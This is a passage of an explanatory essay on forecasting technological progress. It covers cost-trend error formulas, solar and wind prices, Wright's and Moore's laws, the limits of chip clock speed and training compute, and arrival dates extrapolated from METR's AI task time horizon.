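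Actual progress also tended to be slower than predicted over long spans. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, the data showed evidence of a real bias, though there was less of it. Someone who extrapolates a cost trend for 15 or 20 years should therefore expect a somewhat higher cost than the formula gives.

A more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had improved, judging by each technology's full record, including years whose data the hindcasts were not supposed to use. Suppose a technology's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten. A forecaster at the halfway point would have predicted further falls and been badly wrong. But the technology would have shown no improvement over the full 20 years, so Farmer and Lafond would have excluded it from the test.

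The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. In the data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of about 14% a year. The price of coal, which they discuss separately, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Leaving out such cases is reasonable in a study of technologies that improve steadily. But a forecaster looking at a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will improve steadily, so the published errors probably understate the error she should expect.

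Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with randomly chosen halves of their dataset and got similar results. This suggests that the results don't depend on a few technologies, but it can't correct for how the 53 technologies were selected, since every half came from that same set. They had also chosen the original 66 mainly based on what data they could find. They class 39 of the 53 as chemicals (including metals such as aluminium), and only four as computer or electronic hardware.

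### Solar modules to 2030

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which are the panels without installation. A module cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From the 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15.

The forecast for 2030 takes four steps.

1. The span is 17 years, so log cost should change by 17 × −0.10 = −1.7.
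2. The median price is $0.82 × e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or about $0.15 per watt.
3. The bracket in the error formula is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8. Its square root is 5.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × 5.1 = 0.76. Allowing for autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 raises this to about 1.03.
4. For the price not to fall at all, log cost would have to end up 1.7 above the forecast, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of this is about 5%.

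Without autocorrelation, the chance of no fall would be only about 1%, so the choice of θ greatly affects the estimated probability of unlikely outcomes. The model gives about a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42, and a 95% chance of one between $0.02 and $1.13. These ranges are wide partly because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K.

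Module costs for 2023 allow an interim check of the forecast. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical cost of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a median of $0.30 for 2023, so modules were somewhat cheaper than predicted, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. The price would now have to fall by about 6% a year from its 2023 level to reach the median of $0.15 in 2030.

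The solar result is a success for the median forecast but a weak test of the error range. The 95% range for 2023 ran from $0.07 to $1.26, so a price outside it would have been surprising. Forecasters need results from many technologies to tell whether the range is the right width, which is why the hindcasts matter more than the solar result.

The same calculation can compare two technologies. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its cost has no trend. At a drift of −0.10, solar takes about 11 years to fall to a third of its 2013 cost, so it has a 50% chance of being cheaper than the rival in 2024. If the rival's price is as noisy as solar's, that chance rises to only about 71% by 2033, because the uncertainty grows along with solar's expected cost advantage.

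### Wright's law

Moore's law predicts cost from the date, although time alone doesn't make anything cheaper. In 1936, after studying the cost of aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed an alternative, now called Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Applying his law to solar panels or computer chips, whose designs keep changing, goes beyond what he studied.

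In logarithms, Wright's law is also a straight line:

log cost = a + ω × log cumulative production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−0.38</sup>, or 0.77, a fall of 23%.

Moore's law and Wright's law can both be true, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. The economist Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that this happens when cumulative production grows exponentially. Production then doubles at regular intervals, so if cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, it also falls by that percentage at regular intervals. Suppose cost falls by 20% per doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year. Someone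 who looked only at the costs and dates would conclude that Moore's law was right.

Sahal's result implies that the drift equals ω times the yearly growth in log cumulative production. For solar modules, that growth averaged 0.318, so Wright's law implies a drift of −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, which matches the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

Years when production rose or fell sharply do little to distinguish the laws, because each year adds only a small part of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for how much accumulation smooths these swings. If production grows by about 10% a year with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about two points. Cumulative production therefore looks much like a steady exponential trend, even when annual production fluctuates.

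### Comparing the two laws

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production tends to grow exponentially. The study fitted straight lines and assumed that shocks fade. Farmer and Lafond later found that this made its short-term forecasts less accurate than those of the random walk.

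Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with random walks. They used the same 53 technologies except DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production hadn't grown. On the remaining 51, Wright's law was only slightly better, mostly over the longest spans, where there were few forecasts to compare.

Wright's law had a large advantage in this test because Lafond and colleagues used actual future production to make its forecasts. It predicts cost for a stated growth in production, so a real forecaster would have to predict production too, and any mistake would add to the error in cost. Moore's law needs only a date, which makes it simpler and almost as accurate for someone who expects production to keep growing as before.

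The estimates of ω can also be misleading for products whose output grows slowly. Cost records rarely begin with the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production from the growth rate. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, which implies that an enormous amount was produced before the records began. At that rate, cumulative production takes about a century to double, so the 78 years of data don't include a doubling. The estimated ω of −2.6 nevertheless implies that a doubling would cut the cost by more than 80%.

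For solar modules, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts when Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate. However, their longer price record changed the drift from −0.10 to −0.12. Starting from the 2013 price, that change alone would lower the median forecast for 2030 from $0.15 to about $0.10. The τ²/m term in the error formula allows for such revisions.

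The laws give different forecasts once the growth rate of production changes. The table starts from a cost of 100 and uses the solar estimates. In the last column, growth in log cumulative production slows from 0.318 to 0.10 a year.

| Years ahead | Moore's law, or Wright's law with past growth | Wright's law with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 83 |
| 10 | 30 | 68 |
| 20 | 9 | 47 |

Which law is right matters particularly to governments. If making more panels causes them to get cheaper, a government can bring costs down sooner by subsidising sales. If costs fall with time for other reasons, it could wait and buy later. The correlation between cost and cumulative production doesn't settle this, because lower prices can also increase production by leading people to buy more.

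Wartime orders are more informative because governments didn't place them in response to falling prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand lowered costs, but that Wright's law and a simple exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. But Lafond and colleagues cite research in which technologies improved significantly before much commercial production. Production is probably one of several causes of falling costs, along with research and larger factories.

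### Adding up parts with different trends

Solar deployment will have to slow down. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. They also consider that an overall trend may change because a technology's parts are improving at different rates.

They collected costs from 65 countries for solar power and 68 for onshore wind, and split the cost of building a plant into the main equipment (solar modules or wind turbines) and the "balance of system", which is everything else, including installation and permits. For solar power, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind power, turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs haven't fallen.

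Suppose a wind plant costs $1,050 per kilowatt, of which $600 is the turbine and $450 is everything else. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year, the total falls by 2.3% in the first year. Extending that rate for 50 years gives $330, which is less than the $450 that never gets cheaper. The actual total would be $528 and falling by about 0.6% a year. A forecaster with only the total cost would see the trend slow down, but wouldn't know that it had a floor.

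Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the components separately and combined them into an average cost per megawatt-hour of electricity over a plant's life. With Moore's law, solar power reaches about $8 in 2050 and wind power about $43, with wind later leveling off at around $35. With Wright's law and plausible deployment scenarios, the solar forecast for 2050 is $12 to $15, a small difference compared with the forecast's uncertainty.

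They also tested parts of their model on data they hadn't used to fit it. They fitted it to five years at a time, such as 2000 to 2004, then forecast how far each country's balance-of-system costs would be from the world average in later years. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual differences was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. Costs in expensive countries tended to move towards the average over five to seven years, perhaps because installers learn from other countries.

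This result supports the forecasts of differences between countries, but not the forecast of $8 for 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not validate the global trends in the same way, because they had only two short series, one for solar and one for wind. They relied instead on earlier hindcasts of other technologies. Data from dozens of countries doesn't solve the problem, since costs in those countries mostly rise and fall together. By one measure, the raw solar balance-of-system costs contained only about five independent series. Baumgärtner and Farmer did check the wind floor by removing the most recent data and forecasting it, and the forecasts were statistically consistent with the removed data.

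### Milestones without a cost record

All these methods need repeated measurements of something in the same units. Fusion electricity has no such record because nobody has sold any. Five yearly prices would be enough to start using Farmer and Lafond's formula, but the first price can't exist until fusion has reached the milestone most people want to forecast.

Applying another technology's cost trend to fusion has the same problem as choosing a reference class, because fusion plants might get cheaper, as solar modules did, or more expensive, as fission plants did. Even the right rate would show only how quickly costs will change after the first plant opens, not when it will open.

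Fusion does have performance records, such as the plasma temperatures and holding times that Post extrapolated in 1971. The random walk could give extrapolations of these records an error range if the experiments were frequent and comparable enough. It could then be used to predict when a plasma will reach a certain temperature, but not whether the reactor wall will survive, unless someone has also been measuring progress on that.

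Forecasting human-level AI has the same difficulty. In his 2009 forecast, Legg could extrapolate a trend for computing power but had none for algorithms. The error formula can give a range for the future cost of computing, as long as physical limits don't break the trend. But the predicted arrival date could still be wrong by decades if human-level AI needs far more computing than the forecaster assumed.

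## Why hardware trends last and why they end

Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates how far a cost may stray from its trend, but it can't predict that the trend is about to stop. In computer hardware, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose alongside it for decades, then stalled within a few years while the industry was planning for much faster chips.

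### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He based his forecast of the number of components per chip on cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore wrote that it had doubled roughly every year and would probably keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

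According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. An 11-year forecast from so few points would have a very wide error range, so its accuracy was probably partly luck.

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divides the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
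|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Less wasted space on the chip | About 100 | 6.6 |

Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but designers had little wasted space left to remove. Moore thought removing it could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. He forecast a slowdown to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore himself insisted that the popular figure of 18 months wasn't his.

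His second forecast held much longer than he claimed it would. The number of transistors on a chip doubled 25 times in 51 years, from about 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022.

But people have changed what they count. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the cheapest design, and in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chips for sale. The H100 is also close to the largest chip that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia reached 208 billion transistors in its next generation by joining two pieces of silicon in one package, which may not count as a single chip.

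### Four trends under one name

The computer scientist William Gropp says in *Lecture 15* that Moore's law originally meant transistors per chip at constant cost, and that this version hasn't been true for years. People confuse transistors per chip with clock speed and computer performance because all three improved together for so long, but one can improve without the others.

| Quantity | Trend |
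|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2022 |
| Clock speed | Rose about 4,000-fold from 1971 to 2004, then nearly stopped |
| Operations per unit of energy | Still improving, by about 40% a year for AI chips |
| Operations per dollar | Still improving, by about 30% a year for AI chips |

The last two rates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The 30% rate agrees with *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), which found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The paper covers 470 graphics processors (the chips most AI runs on) released between 2006 and 2021.

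The four trends moved at different rates even while all of them still held. The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* reports that over nearly four decades the number of transistors per chip rose by about eight orders of magnitude, while the energy needed to switch one fell by only about five. If each transistor had kept switching as often as before, a chip would have used about 1,000 times as much power.

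### Dennard scaling

The four trends moved together because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why with a rule now called Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the rule.

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each one switches 1.4 times faster. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by about 2, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of about 2.7. This offsets the extra switching, so the chip does more work without getting hotter. If the voltage can't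 be lowered, the chip with smaller transistors uses twice as much power as before.

| Multiplied by, after one shrink | If the voltage falls too | If the voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Around 2004, the supply voltage of transistors almost stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, and engineers had been lowering this threshold along with the supply voltage. But some electrons have enough heat energy to leak through a transistor that is switched off. Each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts, the leakage grows about tenfold. Thresholds had once been around 800 millivolts, so lowering them to 300 would increase the leakage about 100,000-fold.

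For decades this growth in leakage didn't matter in practice because it started from almost nothing. By the early 2000s, leakage was using a noticeable share of a chip's power, and engineers had to stop lowering the threshold voltage. This limit wasn't visible in a graph of past clock speeds because leakage hadn't yet slowed any chip down.

Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved, by doing less work in each step. In the late 1980s one step lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic circuit delays. By 2003 and 2004 it lasted only 12 to 25, and going much lower brought little extra performance. This source of growth was finite, like the wasted space in Moore's 1975 analysis. Shortening the steps also increased energy use. The National Research Council found that, adjusted to the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as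 fast as the older i486 but used 23 times as much power. Air cooling can handle only about 130 watts per chip.

In the 1980s, chipmakers solved a power problem by switching to another type of circuit, CMOS, which used less than a tenth of the energy per operation. When they faced another in 2004, they had no such replacement ready, so they put several slower processors on each chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work among the processors.

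### The 28-gigahertz chip

Chip companies and their suppliers published their plans in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds for the next 15 years, and *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces those projections. The last column gives rough values for the fastest widely sold processors.

| Year | Roadmap's projection (GHz) | What companies sold (GHz) |
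|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3 to 4 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3 to 4 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | About 4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | About 4 |

The projection for 2010 was almost three times too high, and the one for 2016 was about seven times too high. Even in 2024, the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

A textbook chapter, *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, made the same mistake as the roadmap's committee. It noted that clock speeds were doubling every three years and predicted more than 10 GHz by 2010. The committee had become more optimistic shortly before the stall. According to the trade site Design & Reuse, the roadmap's 1999 edition forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, and the 2001 edition raised this to 5.2 GHz.

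Experts knew what might slow the trend. Gelsinger, an Intel executive, named power as a fundamental limit in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001). Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, warned that clock speed could no longer double with each generation of chips, in the same slides that gave the projections. The roadmap therefore included a slowdown, but the actual slowdown was much larger.

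Later editions corrected the error slowly. The 2006 edition still implied 20 GHz by 2012. The committee cut the assumed growth in clock speed from about 17% a year to 8% in 2007, and later to about 4%. Kahng explains the 8% figure in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*. Clock speeds had already visibly flattened, but the committee feared that projecting no growth would stall innovation that other chips needed. The figure was partly a target for suppliers, so it was misleading when read as a forecast.

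According to an analysis that Gropp reproduces, the projections before 2007 were right about how fast individual transistors could switch, but designers couldn't run a whole chip at that speed without overheating it.

### What kept the transistor trend going

A company that wants to make smaller transistors needs new printing machines, masks, materials and testing equipment at about the same time. A shared date keeps suppliers from being ready three years before they have customers, or holding up everyone else by being three years late. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap, and Kahng wrote that the industry could not progress without such coordination. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy.

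Companies can sustain a hardware trend by using a shared roadmap to coordinate the timing of investment and work, but this doesn't fully explain why trends last. Clock speed was in the same roadmap, and the same companies tried to meet its target, but they fell short because they couldn't stop electrons from leaking.

The trend also required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping chip density on its trend took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Some of that spending went on things other than density, so the figure is approximate. It implies that the research needed grew by about 7% a year, doubling about every ten years.

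An industry can afford rising research spending if its sales grow almost as fast. Suppose research costs 10% of revenue and grows by 7% a year while revenue grows by 5%. Research would reach 20% of revenue in about 37 years, or in about ten if revenue stopped growing. Steady growth in transistor counts can therefore depend on rising research spending, and it may slow when the market stops growing, even if physics would allow more progress.

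### Forecasts of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for almost as long as they have relied on it. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years.

Even the industry's own plans were too pessimistic about how fast transistors would shrink. The 1994 roadmap scheduled a new generation every three years, but companies delivered one every two. The 2001 edition again forecast a return to a three-year cycle for memory chips, and Kahng added on his slide, "so we have said before". In 1995 Moore said the trend was "not going to stop soon". By 2014 the computer architect Peter Kogge was telling a conference, "We all believe death of Moore's Law is in sight" (Kogge (2014)).

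The roadmap's method may explain why the predicted end of the trend kept moving back. Its tables mark in red any requirement that has no known solution, which engineers call a "red brick". Engineers can usually see obstacles ten or fifteen years ahead, but they have worked out solutions only for the next few years. Every edition therefore has red bricks some years ahead, and they move to later years as researchers solve the nearest problems. Someone who treats them as the end of the trend will keep predicting that it will end in about a decade, much as fusion forecasters keep postponing the arrival of fusion power.

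The limits to shrinking transistors are real, but the slowdown was gradual and came much later than many people had predicted. The 2001 roadmap projected that the gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off, would be 9 nanometres long in 2016. According to Semiconductor Digest, this matched the most optimistic views of how far transistors could shrink. Gropp shows that later editions pushed their gate-length projections back by three years and then by five. Gates are still longer than 9 nanometres today, even in chips sold as "3-nanometre", a name that no longer describes the size of any part. Chipmakers kept adding transistors by other means, such as building them upwards from the surface. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the time between generations had grown to about two and a half years.

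### Training compute and its price

The computing used in the largest AI training runs grew much faster. *AI and Compute* (2018), by OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold in total.

The compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar was improving by only about 35% a year, so spending on the largest run had to grow about 8.5-fold a year (11.5 / 1.35). If that run cost $10 million in 2018, at this rate the largest run would cost $52 billion in 2022 and $3.8 trillion in 2024, about an eighth of the US economy. Companies could also train for longer, but not by enough to change the result. Anyone could therefore have calculated in 2018 that the trend had to slow down within a few years.

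*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found that training compute doubled every five to six months. At that rate, compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would produce growth of about 200,000-fold.

Growth may also never have been as fast as OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100 systems and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 onwards. OpenAI used fewer systems, chosen because they set records, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used an exceptional amount of computing. If the last system in such a series is ten times above the trend, removing the excess lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 months to about 4.2.

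Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the more reliable inputs to AI forecasts because they "follow from hardware economics". This is true of the price of computing but only partly true of the amount used in training. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 35% a year, better chips account for only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from companies spending more, which depends on what investors and customers will pay.

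The buildings and electricity supply have to grow as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power use and hardware cost doubled about every year. In March 2025 the largest system used about 300 megawatts and had cost about $7 billion. If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and cost $200 billion. This is less implausible than $3.8 trillion for a training run, but the trends can continue for only a few more doublings before a single computer needs as much electricity as a large country.

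Better chips could reduce the electricity needed, up to a point. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage, and estimated that CMOS chips, the type used today, could become about 200 times more efficient than processors were in 2023. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, this would take about 16 years, until around 2039. The estimate is uncertain, and a different type of chip could go further. But the National Research Council warns that many proposed replacements for CMOS work in a similar way and would meet limits of their own.

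### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Ho and his colleagues derived their limit from physics because past measurements could not have shown it. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

S = E / (1 + E/L)

where L is the ceiling and E is the exponential that the curve matches in its early years. When E has reached a tenth of the ceiling, S is E / 1.1, only about 9% lower.

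| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | How far the S-curve is below it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs had typical yearly shocks of about 24%, so a forecaster could easily mistake a 9% gap for an ordinary bad year. With a doubling time of two years, the exponential would grow from a tenth of the ceiling to the ceiling in less than seven years.

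The forecast depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. Suppose the exponential is at 1 today and doubles every two years. With no ceiling, it reaches 32 in ten years. With a ceiling of 100, the S-curve is at 0.99 today and reaches about 24. With a ceiling of 10, it is at 0.91 today and reaches only 7.6. The forecasts differ by a factor of about four, even though the three curves are within 0.1 of each other today.

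A new technology can also replace one that is near its ceiling. Computers went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, single transistors and then chips, and performance kept improving through each change. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computing improved faster than exponentially over the long run, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. A forecaster who knows the ceiling of today's technology still has to judge whether a successor will be ready in time, as CMOS was in the 1980s.

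### Jumps in electronic components

Progress may continue without being steady from year to year. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached. They defined the frontier as the highest such level so far, and counted any rise in it of more than about 26% as a substantial advance.

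The 29 hand-picked capabilities examined in detail showed 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first step accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement.

These figures are weaker evidence for sudden jumps than they seem. By definition, the frontier stays flat until a product beats the record, and a gap in the data can make several years of improvement look like one jump. Rare events also tend not to fall in consecutive years. In a broader set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of the years studied. If they came at random at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they haven't compared their results with a model of rare events or of smooth progress.

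The researchers also used the broader set to test whether more information improves forecasts. One model predicted advances from four facts about the frontier's history. Another added 20 indicators, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. The researchers trained both models only on earlier years, then used them to predict advances in each year from 2005 to 2023.

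The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a case with an advance than to one without, which would be 50% for guessing. The model with the extra indicators scored about four percentage points lower on average than the model without them. It was also overconfident, since advances followed only 10.7% of the time when it gave probabilities between 20% and 30%.

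A model with 24 inputs can easily fit patterns that don't last when it has few advances to learn from. The earliest versions had only 55 cases, and many indicators had missing values. The catalogues also contain no prices or sales figures, which might have been more useful. The result suggests that forecasters should test indicators on later data before adding them to a trend forecast, but it doesn't show that a trend's own history is all they need.

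### Seven tests for a trend

These cases suggest seven questions to ask before extending a trend. The table applies the questions to three trends as they stood when people were using them to make forecasts.

| Test | Transistors per chip, 1975 | Clock speed, 2001 | AI training compute, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the metric stayed the same? | No, Moore changed what he counted | Yes | Yes |
| How many doublings have people observed? | 16 | 11 | 18 |
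| Have earlier forecasts come true? | Yes, the one from 1965 | Yes, for the first few years | None to check |
| Is the cause known, and will it last? | Two of three causes would last | Both causes were running out | Mostly rising spending |
| Can people afford the inputs? | Yes | No, chips were nearing the limit of air cooling | Only for a few more years |
| How far away is the nearest limit? | Lines could become at least five times finer | A few years | A few years |
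| How did someone choose the series? | Leading chips | Leading chips | Record-setting systems |

The number of past doublings would have been a poor guide to whether a trend would last. Training compute had doubled the most times and clock speed had also doubled many times, yet neither kept to its trend. Past accuracy was a poor guide too, since the roadmap's clock-speed projections were reasonably accurate until about 2004. The trends that lasted differed most clearly from those that didn't in their causes, their inputs and their distance from a limit. Forecasters have to learn about these from engineers and accountants, because the trend line doesn't show them.

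What a forecast means depends on the metric and the choice of series. Transistor counts kept growing after Moore changed his metric, but someone who used the 1965 version to predict costs could have been wrong even while the law seemed to hold. All three series also follow the best systems of their time. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that typically only about 1.5% of products came within a quarter of the frontier, so a trend in leading products may be a poor guide to what most people use.

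Three cases are too few to show how much weight each test deserves, and limits are easier to recognise after a trend has hit them. In 2001 experts already knew that power was a problem, but they had also been wrong about earlier obstacles. A fairer trial would apply the tests to many current trends, record the results, and check years later which tests had correctly identified the trends that stopped.

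## From a trend line to an arrival date

As with the $9 trillion target for AI revenue, a forecaster can get an arrival date from a trend only by deciding what level counts as reaching the milestone. If the measured quantity grows exponentially, the formula is

arrival date = now + doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. For example, a quantity has to double three times to grow from 10 to 80, which takes six years if it doubles every two years.

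Forecasters can measure the current level and the doubling time, but the threshold is usually a judgement. If the true threshold is ten times higher than they assumed, the quantity needs 3.3 more doublings. This delays the arrival date by 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and by 6.6 years if it is two years. Forecasters who extend a fast trend can therefore be fairly vague about the threshold, although underestimating it by a factor of a million would still delay the date by more than six years at a four-month doubling time.

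### METR's task time horizon

Many recent AI forecasts extrapolate the task time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the system can work by itself.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure an AI system's task time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If a system completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is the system's task time horizon.

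In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A forecaster might decide that AI has arrived when a system can do a month of work (167 hours) or a year of work (2,000 hours). A month is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, and a year is 7.0. The table starts from May 2026 and uses three doubling times estimated from METR's data.

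| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The date for one-year tasks under the shortest doubling time is earlier than the date for one-month tasks under the longest, so the choice of doubling time matters more here than a twelvefold difference in the threshold. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date in the table is one doubling time too late.

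### How reliable the trend is

The doubling times differ mainly because they cover different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt split the same record by period in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and gave doubling times of about 210 days for the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The 89-day doubling time comes from METR (2026), which used models released since 2024 and a larger set of tasks.

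Starting a trend line in a later year may capture a real acceleration, but it leaves fewer models for estimating that acceleration. For its new set of tasks, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but changes of that size can still alter the slope of a line fitted to a handful of recent models.

In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR had to choose between extrapolating the long-run trend and extrapolating the recent, faster growth. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster growth was real. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

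She didn't take the 12 hours literally, though. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only guessed how long a person would need. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

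METR's March 2026 correction was a smaller problem. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve, and fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the four-month rate. The 89-day estimate predates the correction, so it is probably slightly too short. METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol don't help extend the series, because METR said they weren't robust.

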